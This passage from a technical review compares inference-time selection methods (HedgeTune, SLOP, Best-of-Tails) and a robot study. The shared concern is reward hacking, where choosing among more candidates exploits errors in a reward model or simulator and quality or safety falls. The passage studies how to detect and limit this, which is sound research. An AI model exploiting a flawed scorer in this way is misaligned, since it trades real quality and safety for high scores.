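Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune uses examples of true quality to decide how strongly to select. It converts each score to its within-prompt quantile u, then searches for the selection strength with the highest expected quality. For soft selection with weights exp(βu), the rate at which expected quality changes with β equals the covariance between true quality and u among the selected answers. HedgeTune therefore searches for the β at which this covariance reaches zero, where higher-scoring answers are no longer better on average.

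The same method can set N for ordinary best-of-N, or the average number of candidates for "best-of-Poisson", which draws a random number of answers and returns the top one. When they use quantiles, all three versions need only the order of the scores, enough answers to estimate the quantiles, and some labels of true quality. Zero covariance can also occur at a low point or at one of several peaks, because quality can rise and fall more than once. Estimating quality over the whole range of settings would avoid this problem.

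In one test, Khalaf and colleagues scored 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the scores misleading for the top 5%. Soft selection with the best β had about 10% higher expected quality than best-of-N when there were about 50 or more candidates. They then trained 44-million-parameter reward models on labels from a larger reward model and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When quality rose and then fell as N increased, soft selection with a well-chosen β reached the peak quality and avoided the decline. When the reward model was always misleading, the best β was 0, which means picking at random.

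*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) extends HedgeTune to several evaluators. The method takes a weighted sum of the evaluators' scores and the logarithm of the answer's probability under the language model, with weights fitted to a small labelled sample. A weight can be negative if an evaluator tends to prefer wrong answers. The method needs the actual scores because it adds them.

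Their analysis of questions with two possible answers shows how randomizing can reduce accuracy. Suppose each evaluator alone is right 84% of the time, and its evidence for the correct answer is normally distributed. Combining four evaluators with the best weights raises accuracy to 98% if their errors are independent, but only to 90% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Choosing the answer with the higher combined score achieves these accuracies, whereas soft selection only approaches them as the weights grow without limit.

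### Best-of-Tails

No single strength of selection suits every prompt, so Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, set it from the pattern of the highest scores. Their method requires scores between 0 and 1. It takes the top K of the N scores, where K is about √N, and averages

log((1 − score ranked K + 1) / (1 − score))

over them. The result, κ, is large when many scores crowd near 1. The method then sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a typical value of κ, and draws each answer with a probability proportional to

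(1 + (α − 1)r/λ)^(1/(α − 1)).

When α is near 1, this is soft best-of-N with β = 1/λ, so the weight rises exponentially with the score. When α is 2, the weight rises only linearly. With λ = 0.1, an answer scoring 0.9 is 55 times as likely to be chosen as one scoring 0.5 under the exponential rule, but only 1.7 times as likely under the linear one.

Hsu and colleagues call a large κ a "heavy tail", meaning that many answers score close to the maximum, not that there are rare, extreme errors. In their model, 32% of answers score within 0.01 of the maximum when κ is 4, but only 0.01% do when κ is 0.5. With 100 candidates, κ is 0.69 if the top ten all score 0.95 and the next scores 0.90. If one answer scores 0.8 and the next ten score 0.5, κ is only 0.09, so the method selects more aggressively, even though the lone high score could well be an error and the scores alone aren't enough to tell.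 In their theory, Hsu and colleagues treat the reward model's error as given and compare upper limits on the loss rather than actual losses.

Best-of-Tails also depends most heavily on the scale of the scores. Stretching the scores near 1 changes κ but not the order of the scores. The estimate of κ is also noisy, with a relative error of about 38% for 50 candidates and 18% for 1,024.

The researchers tested three language models and four reward models on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH, with up to 1,024 candidates. In their plots, Best-of-Tails usually avoided the decline that best-of-N showed at large numbers of candidates, and it reached higher accuracy than inference-time pessimism. But their formula for pessimism leaves out Huang and colleagues' threshold, which can exclude low-scoring answers. If the experiments used that formula, they compared Best-of-Tails with a weaker rule than the original.

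### A robot test with known errors

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, tested soft selection on a robot model that turns images and instructions into movements. A simulator predicted the result of each of 75 possible movements, and the researchers introduced three kinds of error into its predictions. They ran 600 episodes per setting and counted those in which the robot completed the task without breaking a safety rule:

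| Error in the simulator | Best-of-75 | Best soft setting |
|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% |

Without selection the rate was 43.8%. The gains from soft selection are modest, given that the sampling error of each difference is about 3 points and the researchers tried four values of β. Correcting the simulator's errors may not explain all of the gains, because best-of-75 reached only 49.8% even with an error-free simulator. The simulator scores only the next few steps, so even a perfect prediction can lead to choosing a movement that causes problems later.

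More candidates also meant more dangerous movements that the simulator predicted to be safe. When object positions were noisy, a rule that accepted only movements predicted to be safe chose an unsafe one 95 times with 5 candidates and 161 times with 75.

Khattar and colleagues also fitted separate weights for safety and progress, following the method of Wang and colleagues. In one group of tasks involving human safety, this raised safe completions under soft selection from 34 to 43 out of 50. Across 57 tasks not used for fitting, it raised the rate only from 52.3% to 53.9% when the simulated arm responded too strongly, and it made results worse when the arm responded too weakly.
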